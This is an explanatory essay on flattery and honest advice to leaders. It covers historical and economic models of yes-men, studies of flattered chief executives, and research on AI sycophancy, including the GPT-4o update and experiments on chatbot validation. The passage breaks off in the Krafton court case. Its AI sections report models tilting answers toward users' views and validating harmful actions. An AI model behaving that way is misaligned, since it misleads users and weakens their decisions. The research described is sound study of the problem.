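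### Multiple advocacy

A leader can also have his advisers argue against one another, so that he depends less on any one person's courage. The American political scientist Alexander George proposed such a system in his 1972 article *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*. He expected government departments to fight for their own policies, and he wanted presidents to use the conflict instead of suppressing it. In his system, advocates argue for different policies in front of the president, who listens like a magistrate and then decides. George thought this would work only if no side had a great advantage in information, staff or influence, the president's office supervised the debate, and there was enough time for it.

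George gave the job of maintaining these conditions to one aide, whom he called the custodian. The custodian helps the weaker side, finds someone to argue for a neglected option, and arranges independent checks on shared assumptions. He should not promote his own policy, because the other advisers would stop trusting him to run a fair debate. Hobbes had objected that eloquent men sway assemblies. A custodian can reduce that danger by making sure the less eloquent side has good evidence and a proper hearing.

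The Bay of Pigs landing suggests why George thought this worth the effort. In April 1961 President Kennedy approved a landing in Cuba by about 1,400 Cuban exiles, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The Central Intelligence Agency had planned the operation and also supplied most of the judgements about whether it would work. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's aides, had opposed the landing in private memos but said little at the meetings, and he later reproached himself for keeping so quiet.

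When Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, he ran the discussion differently. He stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely. One group wrote a case for a naval blockade and another for air strikes, then they exchanged papers and criticised each other's plans. Kennedy chose the blockade. But he consulted only a handful of advisers about removing American missiles from Turkey, a crucial part of the final bargain, and did not tell the others. The crisis therefore only partly supports multiple advocacy, and a single success could not prove much about the method.

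The method also depends on the leader. If he has already decided, he can hold the debate for show and later say that he heard every side. If he has poor judgement, he will be no better at reconciling conflicting advice than Machiavelli's foolish prince.

### Prendergast's model of yes-men

A yes-man is a subordinate who tells his superior what the superior already believes instead of what the evidence shows. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that self-interest can make a subordinate agree too much, even if the boss sincerely wants the truth. Economists usually describe self-interested subordinates as not loyal enough, and Morck includes civil servants among the people from whom hierarchies demand loyalty.

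*Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, explains the model in words. A boss has a rough view of something he wants to estimate, such as the best size for a new factory. A subordinate can get better evidence by working hard, but the boss cannot see how hard he works, and neither of them will ever learn the right answer. Since the boss cannot pay for accuracy, he can only pay the subordinate more when his report is close to the boss's own view.

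Paying a subordinate more for matching the boss's view makes sense while he doesn't know what that view is. Both men are estimating the same thing, so a subordinate who has worked carefully will usually come closer to the boss's view than one who has guessed. But once he picks up a hint of what the boss thinks, he reports his best guess at the boss's view because matching it earns him more.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this moves the report. Suppose nobody has any prior knowledge of the right answer. The subordinate's evidence, the boss's view and the hint of that view each contain an independent error with a variance of 1 (a measure of how widely errors spread). The estimate from the evidence is 10 and the estimate from the hint is 4.

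The subordinate now has two clues to the boss's view. The evidence differs from that view by two errors, the subordinate's and the boss's, so its variance as a clue is 2. The hint differs from it by only one error, so its variance is 1. Because the evidence is less reliable, the best guess gives it half as much weight as the hint, which means one third for the evidence and two thirds for the hint. The report is therefore 10/3 + 8/3 = 6.

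Without any hint, the subordinate would have reported 10. If the hint had been clearer, with a variance of one quarter, he would have given it a weight of 8/9 and reported about 4.7. If the boss had told him outright that his own view was 4, the subordinate would have reported 4, and the boss would have learned nothing.

The boss cannot fully correct for this even if he understands it, because he does not know what hint the subordinate received. In the first version of the example, an honest report would let him halve the variance of his own error. The yes-man's report lets him reduce it by only a sixth, even after he makes the best possible correction for the distortion.

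Paying a fixed salary would remove the subordinate's reason to lie, but also his reason to do the work. Prendergast concludes that some firms do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that bosses who cannot trust reports will probably make more decisions themselves. Governments have traditionally paid civil servants by grade and length of service, which fits the first conclusion. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel similarly defend bureaucratic rules for rewards. Such rules limit favouritism, whereas checking supervisors' judgement directly can turn them into yes-men.

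Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a better contract could get a worker both to work hard and to tell the truth. If so, the conflict between honesty and effort is avoidable and comes from the kind of contract a boss uses. But a president and his advisers rarely have anything like a precise contract for opinions, and much of what an adviser wants, such as access and favour, is hard to write into one.

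Hanson raises a different objection, that real bosses who have yes-men tend to make their opinions obvious. In the model, a boss should hide his view for as long as he can and keep his subordinates from comparing notes, much as Bacon and Hobbes advised. Hanson suggests that real bosses want to display their dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A dictator has no superior, but he may still want his generals and foreign governments to see that everyone agrees with him.

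Finding out the right answer later does not always help either. Boot, Milbourn and Thakor (2002), in *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting*, studied a model in which a vice-president asks an analyst to assess a project, and the analyst wants to look talented. They named the resulting behaviour after sunflowers, which turn towards the sun. Suppose the vice-president is 90 per cent sure that a project is good and thinks the analyst has an even chance of being talented. Talented analysts are always right, and the others are wrong 30 per cent of the time. If analysts report honestly, her estimate of the chance that the analyst is talented falls to 23 per cent when he calls the project bad and rises to 58 per cent when he calls it good.

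The vice-president is being reasonable, but she has given the analyst a reason to agree with her. If she is pessimistic and he wrongly agrees, nobody will discover the mistake, because nobody can see whether a rejected project would have succeeded. Boot and colleagues conclude that a boss with very strong views about a project should decide without consulting an analyst. That saves the cost of a worthless report, but a boss who is certain and wrong will still make the wrong decision.

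Competition for promotion can have the same effect. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for a promotion agree too much with their supervisor when the supervisor already has a strong opinion and little information arrives later. Civil servants with secure posts still compete for promotion.

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, by de Janvry, He and Sadoulet, reports a randomised experiment on Chinese local officials that tested part of this argument. Officials who knew which superior would evaluate them shifted their efforts towards work that this person cared about and could see. Officials who did not know did this less, and their work improved. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers changed the incentive themselves. However, they measured how junior officials spent their effort,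 not whether they gave honest advice, and a head of state's advisers always know whom they have to please.

### Why an insecure dictator avoids able advisers

Prendergast's boss wants good information and designs his rewards to get it, but a dictator may prefer an adviser who can't provide much of it. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, who also published a model of AI advice in 2026, explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A vizier competent enough to identify the dictator's dangerous enemies can also tell which of them are worth joining.

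Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all plots will succeed if the vizier joins them and the rest will fail even with his help. He gains 4 from joining a successful plot and loses 6 from joining a failed one. An incompetent vizier who cannot tell which plots will succeed would lose 1 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A perfectly competent vizier joins the strong plots and reports the weak ones, so half of all plots succeed.

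In this model, the mediocre vizier is loyal because he cannot tell when betrayal would benefit him. A secure dictator, who faces a strong plot only one time in fifty, may accept the risk of betrayal to get a competent vizier's help. An insecure dictator has more reason to choose a mediocre one, although he also has more need of someone who can recognise danger. Even a dictator who hates flattery may therefore surround himself with poor advisers, whereas Aristotle said that tyrants like bad men because they love flattery.

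In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists later called this a "toy model" and compared it to the simple models of the atom in school physics. The model gives a rough idea of how something works but cannot make precise forecasts. It also treats competence as one quality, although a dictator might find a brilliant engineer or treasurer who has no talent for judging conspiracies.

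In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) argues that mediocre subordinates try harder to keep a dictator in power because they have more to lose if he falls, whereas able ones may find work under the next ruler. Mencius had seen the advantage of such alternatives for ministers, who could speak more frankly if they were able to move to another court.

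In a newer model by Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and Scott Gehlbach, the vizier himself is the threat. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes the model's three kinds of ruler. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy, as the model predicts for a ruler too incompetent to be confident of winning a power struggle. Stalin chose Molotov, who was useful but less brilliant than Trotsky. Kemal Atatürk of Turkey could rely on the very able İsmet İnönü because Atatürk was so able himself.

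The new model is consistent with Machiavelli's warning about foolish princes and able ministers, because in the model the rulers who most need able deputies are the least able to keep them safely. Gehlbach's three cases illustrate the three types, but showing that they fit the theory does not test it.

### Flattered chief executives

Chief executives are easier to study than dictators. They have power, many people want favours from them, and their companies publish results. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, surveyed 451 chief executives of American companies and 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them. On average, the managers and directors admitted to exaggerating the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times in the previous year, and to agreeing with his view without fully sharing it 3.31 times.

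Most of these people sat on boards with the chief executive or ran other companies, rather than working under him, and they might want him to recommend them for a directorship. People flattered high-status chief executives more, especially if their own status was lower. One manager said he had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period without mentioning that the whole industry was recovering.

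Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's opinion of his own judgement with what the others thought of it. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one) and to change their companies' strategies less over the next two years (a correlation of −0.29). These connections are modest, and flattery alone would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in overconfidence and 8 per cent in strategic change. In the statistical model, overconfidence went with less change particularly when the company was doing badly.

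Companies that failed to change then tended to keep doing badly, and their boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive. Park and colleagues estimate that at poorly performing companies, an increase in flattery of one standard deviation (fairly large but not extreme) raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64 per cent, so a chance of 10 per cent would become about 16 per cent.

How much people flattered a chief executive was almost unrelated to what they really thought of his ability (the correlation was −0.03), so he could learn no more from their flattery than Tiberius could from the senate's praise. Flattered chief executives received about as much bad news as the others. They apparently knew that their companies were in trouble but were less inclined to blame their own strategy. Plutarch thought that flattery works by confirming a man's opinion of himself, and this result fits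 his view better than the idea that flatterers merely hide the facts.

The study cannot prove that flattery caused the overconfidence, because chief executives were not randomly assigned to receive it. A chief executive who hates changing his mind may attract people who praise him for it. Park and colleagues controlled for many such explanations, including narcissism and, for 313 of the chief executives, earlier overconfidence. The results held, but factors they did not measure may still explain them. They also left out chief executives who departed within three years of the survey, so the estimate about dismissal covers only later departures. Those who left early, however, had received about as much flattery as the rest.

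The 64 per cent figure would be even harder to apply to presidents or kings. Park and colleagues could compare a company with its competitors, but no country has a set of similar rivals fighting the same war. A ruler can also punish a critic much more severely than by refusing to recommend him for a board. That might make flattery more harmful at a court, although an elected president has opponents and journalists who contradict him every day.

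Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that yes-men do the most damage in government, because companies that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. On this view, companies get feedback without flattery from the market, as Carneades' princes did from the horse. Governments usually get slower and less certain feedback than companies. But the chief executives in Park's study had market feedback too, and the flattered ones were slower to act on it.

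Flattery may also make the flatterer less loyal. INSEAD Knowledge describes research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald that found managers who flatter their chief executive come to resent him. The survey covered 3,895 pairs of chief executives and top managers, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the resentful managers sometimes criticised their chief executives to journalists. Unlike the flatterers in Plutarch who turned on Perseus after his defeat, these managers turned on their leaders without any such setback.

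Onlookers also notice how a leader responds to flattery. In experiments with 4,612 participants, *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found that leaders who rewarded flatterers risked looking naive. A leader who cares about his reputation therefore has a selfish reason to resist flattery, but he may not realize this unless someone is willing to tell him how he looks to others.

### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

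A leader whose advisers all agree can ask one of them to play devil's advocate and argue the other side. The term comes from the Catholic Church official who argued against making someone a saint. Assigning the role seems to make criticism safe, since nobody can blame the critic for doing what the leader asked. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement.

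Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments she believed came from three other people, though the experimenters had written them all in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the amount should be low. In some groups the third agreed too, and in others he argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this was his real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same either way, so any difference between these two sets of participants had to come from what they believed about him.

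Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter thought more broadly about both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly gave more reasons for what they already believed. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that sincere disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that they cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

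*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the number and quality of solutions produced by groups with a sincere dissenter and groups with an assigned devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the position he had to defend, some knew that he disagreed, and some did not know what he thought. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than all three. So even a person who believed what he was saying had less effect when the others knew he had been assigned the role.

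These experiments isolate the effect of sincerity very well, but they leave out most of what makes dissent difficult at a court. The participants had no careers to protect, and the dissenter could not lose his position. Nemeth and colleagues also measured thoughts and solutions in a short session, not the quality of a government's decisions over several years. After six months, a president might find a sincere critic so irritating that he stops listening to him or dismisses him. The results give a leader good reason to keep people who really disagree with him, but they don't show how he can learn to tolerate them.

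George Ball's role under President Lyndon Johnson was close to that of a devil's advocate who believes his own arguments. Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, opposed sending large American forces to Vietnam and wrote long memoranda against it from 1964. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the White House, wrote in 1968 that the administration had dealt with Ball's doubts by encouraging him to become its devil's advocate on Vietnam. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and the others feel that they had heard the other side. In July 1965 Johnson listened to Ball's objections at length and questioned him closely, but still sent the troops.

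## Flattery by AI systems: causes and measured effects

George Ball risked President Johnson's favour whenever he disagreed with him. AI systems have no career to protect, yet since 2022 researchers have repeatedly found that they tend to agree with their users, praise them or validate their actions more than the evidence warrants. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

The definition leaves out motive, as Plato's definition of flattery did, and this makes sycophancy easier to measure. A researcher can ask the same question twice, change only the opinion the user expresses, and compare the answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives an example about intermittent fasting. A user who hopes it works is told that the evidence is "quite encouraging", while a user who suspects a fad is told that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary dieting.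 Each answer could be accurate, so a user who checked every sentence might still not notice that the other facts were missing.

An AI system can also flatter someone while contradicting her. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the system replies that she did what was right for her, it disagrees with her but approves of what she did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspectives and self-image. It is harder to test for than agreement about facts because there is usually no correct answer to compare the system's reply with.

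### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further to make it useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this further training for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. It then has the model respond to prompts and rates the responses using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Finally, it adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

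If the people who rate answers slightly prefer those that agree with them, each round of training makes agreement a little more likely. Nobody has to tell the model to flatter, and the raters may not realise they are rewarding flattery. In Tacitus's account, Augustus's rule favoured servile nobles in a similar way.

Cheng and Reshidi summarise the early evidence of sycophancy in language models. Perez and colleagues detected it in 2022 using test questions that language models had written. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that their answers moved towards the user's stated view, even when the substance of the question stayed the same. They traced this partly to human raters who favoured agreeable responses. The same year, Wei and colleagues found that models would agree with a user's false claim even when they could otherwise give the right answer, so more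 knowledge would not have fixed the problem. Sycophancy also increased as models became larger and as developers trained them to follow instructions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

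OpenAI later explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how training can start to favour flattery in this way. Suppose a user is proud of a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 10 on the main signal and 2 on the user's rating, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent, the frank reply gets 8.4 and the flattering one 6.6, so training favours frankness. If the two signals count equally, the frank reply gets 6 and the flattering one 7.5. The flattering reply wins once the main signal's weight falls below about 64 per cent. Until then, a developer could give more weight to users'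 ratings without changing which reply wins.

Before the release, several of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' reaction over the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call". The users' approval could not show whether the model was sycophantic, because people who like flattery will also approve of a flattering model.

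OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed. Still, the company blamed its own reward signals and its own decision to go ahead, even though it had good reason to play the episode down.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers to find out how common the problem was. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly in a quarrel, choosing only posts where the community had decided against the person asking. The last set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They measured how often each model explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned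 to do.

According to the paper's summary, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists the rates for each model. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user in 39.1 per cent of the answers that took a clear position. The models did so in 77 to 94 per cent, or about 87 per cent on average. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. A rate 49 per cent higher than people's would have been only about 58 per cent. The 49 is apparently the average of 48 points for the advice requests, 51 for the quarrels and 47 for the harmful acts.

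The advice requests are the best evidence of the three. For the quarrels, the human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had blamed. A model that answered at random would have excused about half of them, close to the models' actual rate of 51 per cent. The models may have been taking the user's side, or they may have been lenient and would have excused the other person too. For the harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and the models' rates ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek.

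These rates also leave out the majority of answers, which took no clear position. When the researchers counted every answer to the advice requests, nine of the 11 models still explicitly affirmed users more often than people did. The researchers tested the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between March and August 2025.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the Reddit community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other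 to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

People who discussed their own quarrel with the validating version rated themselves about one point (25 per cent) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who got the critical version. They were also about half a point (10 per cent) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at up to 62 per cent for feeling in the right and 28 per cent for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read validation.

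The validating replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things, and in the live conversations fewer than one in ten did. A person can therefore leave such a conversation more certain without having learned anything about the quarrel.

Participants nevertheless preferred the validating replies. They rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Their written comments described the validating version as objective or unbiased about as often (7 per cent) as the critical one (8 per cent). Someone who mistakes a flattering answer for a neutral one has no reason to ask for another opinion, whereas Plutarch's patron knew that there might be flatterers at his table.

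Two obvious remedies did not help. Replies in a machine-like tone influenced people's judgement of themselves as much as warm ones did. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI system had written it, but the reply affected their view of the quarrel just as much. Telling people that advice comes from a machine may therefore make them more sceptical of it without reducing its influence.

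The experiments are good evidence that validation and criticism have different effects, because participants were randomly assigned to receive one or the other. But no group thought about the quarrel without an AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the critical version's rebukes. The researchers considered using neutral replies as a comparison and found that people often took them as approval. They measured what people intended to do in a quarrel but not whether they later made peace. The validating version was realistic, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 affirmed users at close to the same rate when given the same conversations.

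### Advice about choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who consulted an AI with people who did not, and their results were more encouraging. They asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest some money, how much to share with a stranger, or what tax somebody owes. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then decided at once, while others first talked for a few minutes to a chatbot that resembled an ordinary consumer product, or to the same chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

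If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart. After a flattering conversation, people inclined to share money would give more and those inclined to keep it would give less. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

Without AI, the two groups' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much choices vary between people). After the ordinary chatbot, they differed by about 0.81, roughly a fifth less. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were also smaller by 0.12 standard deviations. This gain was modest, but it came from a clearly sycophantic chatbot, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

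The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent. People's choices were then almost as far apart as if they had consulted nobody. The extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the advice, although it did not drive people to extremes.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it gave information to people who allowed for its bias. Someone who expects encouragement from a chatbot will not be much impressed by the usual amount, and may take a lukewarm answer as a warning. This would explain why people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first leaning more than people who used it less. It would also explain why the more sycophantic version did worse, since its users would have allowed for less flattery than they got.

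Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that supporting arguments make people more receptive to opposing ones. A defender of sycophantic AI could claim such an effect by analogy with Castiglione's courtier, who sweetened the rim of the cup so that the prince would drink his medicine. In the study, opposing arguments and facts did no more to bring choices together when more supporting arguments came with them. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign the mix of arguments within each version of the chatbot.

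Users in the study also showed little sign of rewarding harmful flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, but they count against the idea that a company could always win more users by making its model more flattering.

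### How both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues compared a model that always took the user's side with one that always condemned him, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering chatbot's advice can be better than no advice and still worse than it would be without the flattery. The studies agree where they overlap, because in both, more validation left people closer to their original positions.

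The findings about what users like are compatible for a similar reason. A person may prefer being told he is right to being told he is immoral, and still see no benefit in a chatbot that is even more encouraging than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give people about as much validation as they want. If so, competition will neither remove the problem nor make it much worse.

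The effect of flattery probably also depends on the subject. An AI system's explanation of compound interest may help someone even if the system also compliments his investment plan. If he asks about a quarrel with his sister, the system has only his account to work from and few outside facts to offer. His opinion of himself is also at stake, and Plutarch thought this was what flattery damaged. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but deciding how much of three dollars to give a stranger is very different from admitting that one has hurt a relative. They accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is involved.

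Politics is one such area, and the evidence about it is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not affect attitudes to four divisive political issues, but models instructed to be more sycophantic sometimes did. *AI Pandering*, a study of chatbots' conversations with political personas, found that the chatbots pandered most to the extreme personas and sometimes encouraged them to act on their views. This finding doesn't show how many real people the chatbots would persuade.

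Neither main experiment tested the relationship that matters most for advice to the powerful, which is consulting the same adviser every day for years. Conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's study lasted at most four minutes. Over a long relationship, users might learn to discount the flattery, or their idea of what a neutral answer sounds like might slowly change.

### Two models of tilted advice

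Egorov and Sonin (2026), the economists who explained why an insecure dictator avoids able viziers, give a reason to doubt that flattery is harmless to experienced users, even if they can learn to discount it. In their model, from *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, an AI knows more than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person believes he is. It therefore tilts its advice towards what he would like to be true.

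Suppose a minister hopes a tax cut will be cheap. If the AI always understates the cost by 5 billion, a minister who knows this can add it back and recover the true figure. But the AI may also respond less to the facts, for example by answering 12 billion whether the true cost is 10 or 20 billion. Even a minister who understands exactly why it does this cannot tell which cost is the real one. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, sophisticated people filter out the predictable part of the tilt but learn less, because the messages depend less on the truth.

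People who underestimate the tilt do worse because they mistake accommodation for information, and their political preferences start to shape their beliefs about facts. The model also predicts that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice, so the people who most need good advice get worse advice. Becoming more sophisticated helps a person interpret the advice but can make the advice worse.

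In the model, distortion matters most when a person's beliefs and preferences conflict, and less when they point the same way. This is less intuitive than the model's other results, because many people worry about echo chambers, where somebody hears only what he already believes and wants. A minister who wants a tax cut but suspects that it is unaffordable has the most to lose from an AI that reassures him.

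Cheng and Reshidi explain how sycophancy could arise even if nobody rewards agreement. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, the boss pays for reports that match his own view, but in their model the company only wants its AI to look reliable. The company advertises how well the AI does in some field, such as mathematics. A user who asks about tax law does not know whether the AI is equally good at that, and she judges it partly by its answers.

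At first this gives the company a reason to have its AI exaggerate. A good estimate combines what the user already believed with new evidence, giving more weight to more reliable evidence. Suppose the user expects a figure of 100 and the AI's evidence points to 200. If the AI were as reliable as advertised, it might give the evidence a weight of 0.9 and answer 190. If it is less reliable on this subject, with a weight of 0.5, its honest answer is 150. But cautious answers reveal that an AI is weak, so the company would like it to be bolder. With these numbers, the company's best policy in the model is to have the AI answer about 167 if the user never checks anything, and about 153, still a slight exaggeration, if she checks every answer against the truth.

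Most people tend to accept answers they expected and check those that surprise them. Checking hurts a weak model because its answers usually turn out to be further from the truth than a strong model's. If surprising answers attract enough extra checking, the company behind it does better by moving some answers back towards what the user already believed, because fewer people will check them.

This theory predicts that sycophancy will vary by subject, which the explanation from human ratings does not obviously predict. Sycophancy should disappear where the AI is nearly as good as advertised, and also where it knows almost nothing, since an honest answer would then hardly differ from the user's own view. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding by Çelebi and colleagues that models adopt a self-described expert's mistake more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That fits the theory,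 but it also fits the simpler explanation that models defer to the user when they are unsure.

The model also assumes that the company knows how reliable its AI is on each subject, and that users know the company's policy for turning evidence into answers. Neither assumption is very realistic. The point about checking could hold without them, because ordinary training might produce the same result. If users mark an answer down only when they catch a mistake, and look for mistakes mainly in answers they dislike, an AI trained on their ratings will learn to avoid answers they dislike.

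### Newer models and attempts to reduce sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including several current in September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They sent each model the same 60 opening messages, two for each decision, with the user leaning one way or the other. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the added instruction.

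The test showed no significant trend in flattery since 2024, although models became far more capable over the same period. For three models, raising the amount of reasoning before an answer from the lowest setting to the highest also made little difference. The test covers only first replies about economic decisions, so it could miss progress in how models respond to personal confessions or to users who keep insisting.

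Some developers report progress. Anthropic found that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. This need not contradict the flat trend, because one company's model can improve while the average across companies stays the same, and the two tests measured different behaviours.

Developers can fairly easily change how sycophantic a model is. Conlon and Schwardmann sharply increased sycophancy by adding one instruction, and OpenAI used new instructions as an emergency measure against it before withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Wei and colleagues reduced it in 2023 by training models further on simple synthetic data. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to withhold a model because of its behaviour even if users liked it. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests because they doubt that companies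 will give up a feature that brings people back.

Users also have some influence over flattery. Tests for sycophancy vary the opinion that the user reveals, so a user who keeps his opinion to himself, as Bacon advised kings to do in council, gives the system less to agree with. If Cheng and Reshidi are right, checking welcome answers as often as unwelcome ones would also help. In their model, this removes the reason to agree, although some exaggeration remains.

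A developer can also overcorrect for flattery. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for those that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This resembles the behaviour of Aristotle's churlish man, who opposes everything. A model that opposed everything its users said would get a perfect score on a test that counted only how often it disagreed with them.

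## AI advisers to executives and governments

Most of the research on sycophancy studied volunteers or strangers' quarrels. Powerful people seldom let anyone watch them take advice, so the evidence on their use of AI comes from a lawsuit, some public admissions, released records and anonymous officials. This evidence probably overstates the failures, because when a chatbot talks a chief executive out of a bad plan, nobody has a reason to sue and people outside the executive's office may never hear of it.

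### The Krafton case

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026) gives the fullest account of a powerful person taking advice from a chatbot. It is a ruling from the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between American companies. Judge Will drew on three days of testimony and hundreds of documents, including internal messages from Krafton, a South Korean games company.

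In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, reaching the full amount at about $150 million. The two founders and the chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of the studio's operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for causes such as fraud or gross misconduct.

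In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would lead to an earnout of about $192 million. They valued the studio at about half that. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, who had led the studio's purchase, thought he had paid too much and was afraid of looking like a "pushover".

Park, a Krafton executive, told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape, which would weaken any legal case for holding it back. On 2 June she warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money even if it dismissed the three men for good cause, and that it would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim had also brought in the legal department, but Will quotes warnings only from Park in her account of these days.

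Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel", much the same unwelcome answer a colleague had given him. He complained to Park that under this contract "we can only be dragged around" and wrote, in translation, that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" in this way. That wording may mean that its earlier answers had been more hopeful, but nobody can check because Kim deleted the conversation.

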